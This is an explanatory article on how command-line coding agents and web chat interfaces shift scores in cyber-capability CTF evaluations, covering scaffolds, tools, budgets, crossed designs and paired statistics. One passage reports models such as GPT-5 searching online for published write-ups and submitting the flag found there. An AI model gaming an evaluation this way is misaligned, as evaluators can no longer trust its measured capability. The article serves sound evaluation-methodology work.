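# Comparing command-line coding agents and web chat interfaces in cyber-capability evaluations

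## What a terminal coding agent and a web chat each add to a model

A cyber-capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or recovering an encrypted message. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these evaluations to judge how much a system could help an attacker or a defender. They usually publish the result under the name of a model, the trained network that takes in and produces text. But a model needs other software to send it text and handle its output, and the same model can score differently on the same tasks when that software changes.

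A web chat is a vendor's browser page or app where a person converses with a model, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. A command-line coding agent, or CLI agent, is a program that lets a model read files, run commands and act on the results in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are widely used examples. Both run in a terminal, a window where a person types commands instead of clicking.

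### The working parts

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes how Codex works. The software assembles a text, called the prompt, and converts it into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens, and the software turns these back into text. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Codex resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the prompt keeps growing until it approaches that limit.

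The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a model plus a harness, and splits the harness into six jobs: presenting observations, building the context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, keeping state such as files and notes, and verifying results. A web chat has a scaffold too, though the user sees little of it.

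A tool is anything that lets the system do more than write text, such as run a command, open a file or search the web. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The scaffold, not the model, carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. Bolin calls the whole process, from the user's message to that final message, a turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

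Evaluators often use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string called the flag. This makes success easy to check. The solve rate is the share of tasks that a system solves under stated conditions and within a stated budget. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran CLI agents on 104 CTF puzzles about web applications. They planted a new random flag before each run so that a memorised flag would not solve the puzzle, and capped spending at $0.75 per puzzle in their main comparison.

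Even with all of that fixed, one system can have several solve rates, depending on how many attempts it gets. Codex with the model GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 puzzles in each of two passes, with 59 solved both times and 81 solved at least once. Pass@k is the share of puzzles solved at least once in k attempts, so Codex's pass@1 was 67% and its pass@2 was 78%.

### One puzzle through both systems

Suppose a contest organiser takes a page of text with a flag somewhere inside it and encodes the page with a homemade cipher. The cipher repeats a secret key of four bytes along the whole text and combines each byte of text with a byte of key by exclusive-or, written ⊕, an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. With m for the message, k for the key, c for the encoded result and i for the position:

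c(i) = m(i) ⊕ k(i mod 4), and therefore k(i mod 4) = c(i) ⊕ m(i)

The second equation is the weakness, because anyone who knows four consecutive bytes of the message and their position can calculate the key. All flags in this contest begin with the five characters "flag{", which provide enough known bytes. The solver does not know where the flag starts, but can try every position, calculate the key each one implies, and keep the result that reads as ordinary text. The file stores the encoded bytes as several thousand hexadecimal digits, and the organiser has made decoding harder by inserting a stray character that is not a hexadecimal digit.

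In a web chat that cannot run code, the attempt might go like this.

1. The person uploads the file and types out the task. If they leave out a detail, such as the length of the key, the model has to work without it.
2. The model replies with a short script. It has no means of testing the script, and it has overlooked the stray character.
3. The person saves the script on their own computer and runs it. Someone without Python installed, or without any idea how to run a script, may stop here.
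4. The script fails with an error that gives the exact position of the bad character. The person reports this back. If they paraphrase ("it complains about a number"), the position is gone.
5. A corrected script runs but prints gibberish, because it assumes that the page begins with the flag. Pasting gibberish into a browser can change or drop unprintable characters, so the text that reaches the model may differ from what the script produced. A person may also decide at this point that the model is not up to the task, and close the page.
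6. The model proposes trying every position. The person runs the third script and reads off the flag.

Between the upload and the flag, the person has copied text across by hand five times and had to choose to continue each time. This can still be quick when the task is easy and the person is skilled. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas pasted the first challenge of PicoCTF, a student contest, into Claude.ai word for word. The only hitch was that he had to download a third-party program, after which Claude solved the challenge immediately.

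A CLI agent takes the same puzzle along another path.

1. The person opens a terminal in the folder that holds the file, starts the agent and types one sentence. The scaffold puts a good deal in front of that sentence. In Codex CLI this includes a system message from OpenAI's server, a list of tools, instructions written for the particular model, and a description of the sandbox, the enclosure that limits what commands can touch.
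2. The model requests the contents of the file, and the scaffold adds them to the prompt. A scaffold that shortens long files can lose information here.
3. The model writes a script and requests permission to run it, if the settings require permission. With nobody at the keyboard, the work waits. If the person refuses, the model has to find another way or give up.
4. The script fails. The scaffold returns the error message with the position of the stray character intact, and the model corrects the script and runs it again. Nobody has to decide to go on.
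5. The second script prints gibberish, and the third tries every position. If it carelessly prints every candidate decoding, the output can fill the context window. The scaffold then resorts to compaction: it replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear.
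6. The flag appears in the output, and the model ends the turn with an ordinary message. A turn ends in just the same way when the model announces a wrong answer or asks the user a question, and an unattended run goes no further.

Compaction can lose the model's goal as well as details such as the length of a key. Anthropic entered Claude in a 2025 network-defence contest where one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled the context at each login. The scaffold summarised it and passed the summary to a fresh instance of the model, which no longer had the goal of logging in.

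Anthropic also used both routes within a single contest, PicoCTF in March 2025, where Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges. Its score rose most slowly while a researcher typed challenges into Claude.ai and discussed them with Claude, and faster when Claude had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. This is consistent with the two walk-throughs. But the researchers did not assign challenges to the routes at random, and one route may have received more of the easy ones, so the record indicates which route helps more but not how much more.

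### Where the simple contrast fails

Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code distinguishes agents from "chat-based assistants that only respond with text you must apply yourself". Anthropic's web chat no longer fits that description. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, Claude can write and run code in a sandbox on every plan, including the free one. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT writes and runs Python on uploaded files and keeps its working state between steps. By January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison had found that ChatGPT could also run ordinary terminal commands, use about ten other programming languages, install packages and download files from the web. Either chat could work through the puzzle above, from the uploaded file to the flag, without the user copying anything by hand.

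These sandboxes mostly lack open network access. ChatGPT's Python environment cannot make external web requests, and Claude's can by default reach only a short list of approved sites, mostly package repositories. Under default settings, neither can connect to a CTF task that runs on a live server. This rules out all 104 puzzles that Dhakal and colleagues used, since each requires contacting a target. Anthropic also limits files to 30 megabytes and restricts how long a task may run.

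Network settings vary by plan and by how an evaluator accesses a vendor's models. Anthropic's help page gives two conflicting defaults for Team plans, with network access off in one passage and on for package sites in another, so an evaluator has to check the account itself. The code sandbox in Anthropic's API has no internet access.

CLI agents are more restricted by default than their reputation suggests. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex CLI's defaults block network access for commands, prevent writing outside the working folder, and limit web search to a stored index instead of live pages. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* adds that when a script launches Codex without a person present, the run starts by default in a read-only sandbox. The agent then cannot save even the short decoding script from the example. An evaluator who accepts every default could therefore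 end up comparing a web chat that writes files and installs packages with a CLI agent that does neither.

Claude Code's defaults also depend on its version. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most commands and blocks those it rates as risky. Earlier versions started in this mode only on some paid plans. The change matters for security work because the classifier may block commands that the task needs.

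Users also change the defaults. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a practitioner who prepared for a contest by loading a virtual machine with security tools, opening a separate Claude Code session for each challenge and switching off the permission checks. His results for Claude Code therefore reflect those choices as well as the product.

### What each product shows and records

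The table lists what the vendors' current documentation provides for reconstructing a run. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a scaffold sends before the conversation.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Claude web chat | ChatGPT web chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Goes out with every request; the user can add to it or replace it | Public code holds the instructions for each model; OpenAI's server sets the system message | Help page offers no view of it | Help page offers no view of it |
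| Model name | User selects it at the start or during a session | Optional telemetry records it when a conversation starts | Help page describes no record | Help page describes no record |
| Tool calls | A plain-text file on the user's computer keeps every message, tool use and result | A machine-readable stream lists commands, file changes and web searches; session files stay on disk by default | User sees summaries and can review actions in the sandbox | User can review the generated code and its output |
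| Token counts | A command shows what is filling the context window | The stream gives input, cached, output and reasoning tokens for each turn | No count on the help page; work draws on the plan's usage limit | No count on the help page |
| Version number | Numbered releases | Numbered releases; optional telemetry attaches the number to each event | None on the help page | None on the help page |

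A product may show an item that its help page doesn't mention, and checking the screen may settle the question. Still, command-line agents and web chats differ greatly in record-keeping. Dhakal and colleagues could store every command, intermediate file, token count and cost from their CLI runs, along with exact version numbers such as 0.142.5 for Codex. A web chat user has to assemble whatever record they can from the conversation and their own notes.

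The CLI record also has gaps. Bolin explains that when Codex compacts a session, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that stands in for the earlier conversation, so an evaluator can see that compaction happened but cannot read everything that was kept. The optional telemetry is off by default, so an evaluator who wants it has to turn it on before the run.

### Six differences behind one model name

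Two runs can carry the same model name and differ in any of the following.

- Scaffold: the instructions, the loop and the rules for stopping. This can vary within one product, since a user of Claude Code can replace the entire system prompt and keep the rest.

- Tools: what the system can do, and in what form the model receives those abilities. In software tasks, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, cut token use by 56.3% at a similar success rate just by having the model write Python in place of separate tool calls.

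- Human operator: the person who words the task, passes on results and decides when to quit. Their work may come long before the run. In a contest described in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, one team spent about 500 hours building its AI system and another spent 17 hours refining prompts for existing ones. Some studies measure the person and the system together and report uplift, the improvement in people's results when they have an AI system, compared with people who do not.

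- Serving model: the network that in fact produced the answer. It can differ from the one the user selected, for instance through fallback, when a product passes a request to another model, usually because a safety classifier flagged it.

- Context: the text the model had available at each step. Claude Code saves notes for itself and loads them at the start of later sessions, so a second attempt at a puzzle in the same folder may begin with lessons from the first. Anthropic documents a "bare" mode that starts without those notes.

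- Budget: the money, tokens, time and attempts available before the run has to end. Dhakal and colleagues set theirs in dollars per puzzle. The practitioner at Include Security had the weekly limit of a $100-a-month subscription, which turned out to last just long enough for the whole contest.

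## Deciding what to compare and designing the runs

Whether those six differences undermine a comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The person who copies scripts between a web chat and a terminal confounds a measurement of the model, but is part of what the evaluator is studying if the question is what people get out of web chats.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they pick tasks. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document for simpler tests than agent runs but notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. Someone comparing a CLI agent with a web chat usually has one of three questions in mind, and a single score cannot answer all three.

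### Three questions

Some evaluations measure what a model can do when well equipped. They help estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of the model, since the attacker would also look for the best setup. The evaluator supplies full tools and a large budget, tries several scaffolds, and removes delays caused by waiting for a human. The best setup doesn't have to be a commercial product.

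A company choosing between tools needs to know how each product performs as shipped. Testing this requires default settings, a recorded version and subscription plan, and an operator who follows a script: paste the task, run whatever the model proposes, and return the output unedited. Improving the setup would invalidate the result, because the score would describe a product that customers do not receive.

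To measure what a person achieves with the product, the evaluator recruits people, assigns them at random to the CLI agent, the web chat or neither, and scores their results. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such uplift studies as evaluations in the style of randomised controlled trials.

Suppose a web chat solves 35% of a set of tasks with an expert operating it. If the expert kept to the script, the figure measures how well the product performs. It is only a lower bound on what the model could do if well equipped, and it gives no information about what a novice would achieve.

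The same data can also support one kind of claim far better than another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, took nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, and estimated how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, which only have to survive new tasks, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone have to survive a change of scaffold as well, and scored between 0.148 and 0.841. For t tasks and s scaffolds, the formula for models is:

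reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t·s))

M is the variance between models. MT is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, MS is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remainder. Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t·s) but doesn't change MS/s. On the least reliable benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to rank models but has run each in a single scaffold may therefore gain little from adding tasks. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and none of the nine benchmarks tests security skills.

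### Which scaffold each model should get

One option is to run every model in a common scaffold. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models this way in *Claw-Eval*, with the same tools and no model-specific prompts or retry rules. They object to benchmarks that test a model inside a full product, because nobody can then attribute the score to the model itself. A common scaffold also stays the same until the evaluator changes it, whereas vendors update their products on their own schedule.

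But a common scaffold can suit one model better than another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mostly uses two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises, others propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action goes ahead. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would have favoured one of them. The more basic problem for a comparison of interfaces is that running every model in the same scaffold removes both the CLI agent and the web chat from the experiment.

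A second option is to run each model in its vendor's own scaffold. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for doing this alongside a common scaffold. It credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the recent improvement in real-world use, and says that tests in METR's own software miss that improvement. The post also claimed that METR never tests models in those products, but a reply corrected this.

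METR's results don't support the idea that vendor scaffolds give a large advantage. METR measured time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tasks run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, and the result might have been different if a person had been there to answer. The result also covers only two models, which have since had several successors.

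Running each model in its native scaffold suits a comparison of products, but it is a poor way to rank the models themselves. If Opus runs only in Claude Code and GPT-5 only in Codex, a gap in their scores could come from the models, the scaffolds or how well each model fits its scaffold.

The third option, trying several scaffolds and reporting each model's best score, comes closest to answering the capability question. It takes more runs, and it favours whichever model gets more of the evaluator's effort. It also inflates scores if the evaluator picks the best scaffold and reports its score on the same tasks, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Tuning on one set of tasks and reporting on another avoids this inflation. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 2 to 5 items for exploration,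 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 40 CTF tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, too few to separate most systems. An evaluator with few tasks does better to tune on old puzzles and save all the new ones for the final score.

### Why a failure sets only a lower bound

If a model solves a puzzle in a web chat without outside help, the model can solve that puzzle. If it fails, the evaluator has learned something about one combination of model, tools, scaffold, operator and budget. Write S(m, u) for the long-run solve rate of model m in setup u. Then:

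capability of m when well equipped = the highest S(m, u) over all setups u ≥ S(m, web chat)

A score from one setup can match the model's capability or fall below it, but can exceed it only through luck in the sample of runs.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of scaffold can lower a model's score. It tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on general-assistant questions that require browsing and reading files, with three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with its worst scaffold than with its best. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models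 would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

Budget limits cause failures too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models in a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a lower cap would have seen every model fail and could easily have attributed the failures to a lack of skill.

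When the question is about the product, a failure caused by the interface still counts. If a web chat cannot reach the target server, a customer using it cannot either, so zero is the correct score.

### Filling all four cells

A crossed design runs two models through two interfaces, which makes four combinations. Evaluators often run only two of them. Suppose that model A in a CLI agent solves 60% of some tasks, and model B in a web chat solves 35%:

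| | CLI agent | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | not run |
| Model B | not run | 35% |

The gap of 25 points splits into two parts:

S(A, CLI) − S(B, chat) = [S(A, CLI) − S(A, chat)] + [S(A, chat) − S(B, chat)]

The first bracket is the effect of the interface on model A, and the second is the difference between the models in the web chat. Both contain S(A, chat), which nobody measured. The interface accounts for the whole gap if model A would have scored 35% in the web chat, while the difference between the models accounts for all of it if model A would have scored 60% there. The scores in the two diagonal cells are consistent with both explanations, and running more tasks in those cells cannot show which is correct.

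The evaluator needs the fourth cell, model B in the CLI agent, to tell whether the interface affects both models equally. Suppose model A scores 50% in the web chat and 60% in the CLI agent, while model B scores 35% and 40%. The CLI agent then adds 10 points for A and 5 for B, and the difference between those gains is the interaction. When the interaction is large, the evaluator has to report the interface's effect separately for each model, because no single value describes both.

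In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design for separating the effects of model and harness. They require the same task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules in every cell. Their experiment used three models and three harnesses on 100 software tasks, with two runs per cell. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first under one of the three harnesses.

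The design somewhat favoured that outcome, because the researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to fully equipped. Some of the changes in rank also rest on tiny score differences. Under the middle harness, the top two models differed by half a point, or one run out of 200. The grid shows that rankings can depend on the harness, but its ratio of harness effect to model effect should not be applied to other comparisons.

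The off-diagonal cells are harder to fill with a web chat, since a vendor's chat page generally offers only that vendor's models. The practical choice is to use two models from the same vendor, provided both are available in its chat and its CLI agent. The evaluator cannot fix every model setting in a chat, so the grid will be less controlled than Zhang and colleagues' grid.

### Matching the budgets

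It is hard to choose a unit for giving both systems equal budgets. Agent research usually uses tokens, but web chats don't show a token count. Money is awkward because an API charges CLI runs for each token, while a chat subscription has a flat fee and usage limits. Turns are worse, since ten turns in a CLI agent can include far more work than ten in a chat. Elapsed time works for both systems, but the chat's total includes the operator's typing and breaks.

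Researchers studying what people achieve should count the time spent waiting for a person to relay messages, but those studying the model should subtract it or use a scripted relay. The first group should also record human minutes separately, since a CLI run may take an hour of machine time and only two minutes of a person's attention. In either case, it is sensible to fix one limit in advance, such as an hour of elapsed time per task, and to log every other quantity visible in the product.

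The size of the token limit matters, as well as whether it is fair. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* keeps results comparable between models but also limits their success. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives AISI's figures for larger budgets. Models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. A small cap is therefore reasonable for tracking a trend but poor for measuring what a model can do, especially since it first cuts off the longest tasks, which matter most for judging danger.

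If the budget allows, an evaluator should set a generous cap and then calculate the score at smaller caps by counting runs that had not finished by then as failures. METR did this to check whether Claude Code had been limited by its token allowance. Performance was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Dhakal and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.5 a higher spending cap than GPT-5, made a similar check and found that GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of 104 puzzles within the older model's cap. The method is imperfect when agents can see their remaining allowance, as METR's could, because they may pace themselves and would then have worked differently under a tighter cap.

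### Repeated attempts

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so one run per task is a noisy measurement. If a model has probability p of solving a particular task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task with p = 0.3 has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 83%. Ye and colleagues also report the stricter Pass^k, the share of tasks that a system solves in all k attempts. For the same task, Pass^5 is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

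The formula applies to each task separately and gives the wrong result when applied to an average. Codex with GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 67%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the formula would give a pass@2 of 89%, but the actual figure was 78%.

The right measure again depends on the question. A CTF player can check a flag by submitting it, so one success in five attempts is enough, and pass@k describes what an attacker who keeps trying would achieve. When nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, pass@k overstates how useful the system is. Pass^k, which measures whether every attempt succeeds, suits a defender who needs the same job done every night. The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Pass^3, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score.

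Interface comparisons can easily end up with unequal numbers of attempts. A chat user who dislikes an answer presses the retry button or opens a new conversation, often without thinking of it as another attempt. If the user retries twice and the CLI agent gets one run, the comparison is between pass@3 and pass@1. The evaluator has to define an attempt beforehand, for instance as everything between pasting the task and either finding the flag or reaching the time limit, and start each attempt in a fresh conversation for chat or an empty folder for the CLI agent.

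### Flags and published solutions

A model may have seen a public CTF puzzle in training, or may find the answer online during the test. Fresh random flags, like those Dhakal and colleagues planted, don't prevent a model from using a memorised method. Players publish step-by-step write-ups of their solutions, and a system that follows one will recover the new flag as well as the old one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past transcripts and found models using the internet to get walkthroughs and answers for CTF tasks. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of CTF puzzles, CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. In one case, GPT-5 fetched a write-up and submitted the flag printed in it. CyberScoop reports that AISI also saw models searching the internet for solutions in newer CTF evaluations.

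If a web chat with live search beats a CLI agent that has only a stored index, its advantage in search could be mistaken for skill. Turning search off on both sides removes the imbalance, but the chat is then no longer in its shipped state. To compare the products as shipped, it is better to leave search on and use puzzles that have no published solution. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, run agents in live contests, after confirming that an existing agent with added web search could exploit reused puzzles. But a live contest happens only once, so nobody can repeat the run later with another interface.

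A scaffold can also introduce contamination. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the agents supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions. Someone has to read the transcripts, whatever precautions an evaluator takes.

### Forty tasks, two systems

Suppose the earlier invented scores of 60% and 35% come from 40 new CTF tasks. Each system had one attempt at every task, with an hour per attempt.

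| | Web chat solved | Web chat failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI agent solved | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| CLI agent failed | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

Because both systems attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task with McNemar's test. The 26 tasks on which the systems had the same result don't show which is better, so the test uses only the 14 discordant tasks. The CLI agent did better on 12 of these and the web chat on 2.

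If the systems were equally good, each discordant task would be a fair coin toss. The number of ways to get exactly 12 heads in 14 tosses is 91, for 13 heads it is 14, and for 14 heads it is 1. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences, so:

P(12 or more) = (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0065

The web chat could also have come out ahead, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.013. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 77 comparisons. By contrast, Codex's two passes with GPT-5 disagreed on 22 puzzles and split 11 to 11, in line with the even split we would expect when comparing a system with itself.

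A p-value gives no idea of the size of the difference, so the evaluator also needs intervals. By Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, the 95% interval is 45% to 74% for the CLI agent and 22% to 50% for the web chat. These overlap, which people often take to mean that there is no real difference. But they ignore the pairing. With b = 12, c = 2 and n = 40, an approximate interval for the paired difference is:

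(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.25 ± 0.17

The advantage is therefore somewhere between 8 and 42 points. This range is enough to tell which system did better on tasks like these, but it is far too wide to give a precise estimate of the difference.

The result is also fragile. If the web chat had won one of the CLI agent's 12 tasks, the split would be 11 to 3 and the p-value 0.057. If the transcripts showed that the CLI agent found published solutions to three of its 12, dropping those tasks would leave a split of 9 to 2 and a p-value of 0.065. An evaluator should decide how to treat such tasks before seeing which interface won them.

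Repeated attempts would make the result steadier, but three runs on each of 40 tasks are not 120 independent results, because a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others. Starace accounted for this by resampling whole questions together with all their attempts, while AISI resamples both tasks and runs. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each task along with the overall accuracy. In tests on 22 models, NIST found that this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

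The design of the comparison determines what the evaluator can conclude about the interface from the 25-point gap, and no statistical test can settle this. If the CLI agent ran model A and the web chat ran model B, the p-value of 0.013 applies to the two systems as wholes, and the interface may account for all of the gap or none of it. If both ran model A, the evaluator can attribute the gap to the change of interface, provided that the web chat used model A throughout. Even then, "interface" covers the scaffold, the tools, the operator's work and any mismatch in budget. The table would look the same whether the web chat lost most of its tasks because it could not reach a server or because its operator gave up too early.

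## Matching the tools each system can use

Evaluators can tell whether a failure came from a missing tool or the model's mistake only if they know what each task requires and what each system provides. One system may lack an ability altogether, such as a way to reach the target, which can make a task impossible. If both systems have the ability but in different forms, such as a shell in one and a menu of named operations in the other, the difference mostly affects how much work a strong model does to get the same result.

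### What a chat sandbox lacks

The table assumes a web chat with a code sandbox like those in ChatGPT and Claude, which run commands but have little or no access to the open network.

| Tool | What the chat typically lacks | Tasks that suffer | Signs in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Long-running jobs; everything, if code execution is off | Anything that takes trial and error or a long search | Scripts with no output after them; a job that stops at the time limit |
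| Installed analysis programs | Debuggers, disassemblers and other specialist software | Reverse engineering, memory corruption, some cryptography | "Command not found", a failed installation, then a homemade substitute |
| Network access to the target | Any route to the task's server | Web tasks and all others with a live service | Connection errors, or a finished script with instructions for the user to run it |
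| Browser | A browser that runs a page's scripts and stays logged in | Web tasks that span several pages | The model guesses from page source what the page would do |
| File upload | Room for large files | Forensics on disk images and network recordings | The model asks for an excerpt, or works on part of the file |
| Web search | Often nothing; the chat may search live pages while the CLI agent has a stored index | Tasks that depend on obscure documentation | Search calls and cited pages, which may include a published solution |
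| Graphical display | A screen on which a program can open a window | Work with programs that have no command-line version | An error about a missing display |

Three of these rows are easy to confuse because they all look like "internet access". A search tool returns text from public pages, but it does not let a script in the sandbox open a connection. It also can't find a CTF server on an evaluator's private network, because that server has no public page. A chat that can search the web may therefore still be unable to contact the target.

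One task in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 CTF puzzles, shows how misleading the resulting failure can be. The solver receives the source code of a login page with a dummy flag in it, and the real flag exists only on a running server. A model in a web chat could find the flaws and write a working exploit but have nowhere to run it. It could also submit the dummy flag. Both attempts would score zero, though the first involves nearly all the skill the task is meant to test. *Cybench* also breaks its tasks into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the flaw. A solver can answer the first four of this task's five questions from the source code alone, so partial credit would distinguish the two attempts.

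Missing programs are less likely to decide the outcome. The sample tasks in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a set of 200 puzzles from a student contest, list SageMath for a cryptography problem, Ghidra for analysing a compiled program, and netcat and curl for contacting servers. A model with Python can sometimes write its own replacement for the first two, but this makes the transcript longer, and the attempt may run out of time.

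### What Kali Linux adds

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* gives the clearest figure for the value of installed programs. It covers ten models from seven providers on all 200 NYU puzzles. The researchers built an environment on Kali Linux with more than 100 testing tools already installed. The solve rate there was 9.5 percentage points higher than in Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, which would be 19 puzzles over the whole set. The two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus at 59% and Gemini 3 Pro at 52%, were only 7 points apart, so an evaluator who ran one in Kali and the other in Ubuntu could easily have ranked them the wrong way round.

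Extra instructions, by contrast, often lowered the score in well-equipped environments. This was true of both kinds the study tested, tips for each category of puzzle and auto-prompting, in which a separate agent examines the puzzle and writes the opening prompt. An evaluator who adds hints to make up for a chat's missing tools therefore introduces a second difference between the systems, and the hints may well lower the score.

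The 9.5-point difference is for a bundle of over 100 tools, so readers can't tell from it which tools mattered. It is also a poor estimate of what a web chat loses, because the agent in the study could run commands in both environments, whereas a chat sandbox may have neither the programs nor a network connection to the server.

Some of the NYU puzzles are also faulty. Lee and colleagues found some with missing set-up files, some that point to addresses no longer available, and others that nobody can solve because essential files are absent. *CyberEvolver* (2026) dropped eight puzzles that would not start reliably in its sandbox and used the other 192. Such faults lower every system's score, but they distort a comparison only when they affect one side more than the other, for instance when a puzzle starts in the CLI agent's container but not in the copy set up for the chat.

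### Cybench's four scaffolds, and what came after

Earlier evidence on extra tools was mixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the Cybench puzzles with four scaffolds, all in Kali Linux. In "structured bash", the model wrote down its reflections, plan and reasoning before each command. In "action-only", it wrote only the command. "Pseudoterminal" let the model keep a terminal session open between steps, and "web search" added a search tool. The table gives the share of the 40 puzzles solved at least once in three attempts, without the intermediate questions.

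| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

The Cybench team concluded that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, and suggested that a more expressive tool also adds complexity that can hinder a model. The evidence for this is thin. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so the score changes mean that with the open terminal session, Claude solved one more puzzle and GPT-4o solved three fewer. The agents also had only 15 steps and could see only their last three exchanges, which left little room to benefit from a better tool.

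Google's Project Naptime, also from 2024, gave a model a debugger, a code browser and a place to run Python, because human vulnerability researchers rely on such tools.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *CyberEvolver* gives the best result in the original NYU paper as 10 of 200 puzzles, with GPT-4, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus reached 59% in the Kali study. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes basic CTF puzzles as saturated, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says the same of many established benchmarks of offensive skill. Two systems that solve nearly every puzzle will score about the same even if their tools differ, so an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a missing debugger needs puzzles hard enough to require one.

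### Agents that work through a screen

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as computer-use agents, which work through a graphical interface rather than a terminal. They look at images of the screen and act by clicking and typing. The 36 tasks were web puzzles, including 26 from the NYU set and eight from Cybench, and the machine had Kali's security tools. Each attempt ended after 30 steps. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four tasks (11.11%), and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved none.

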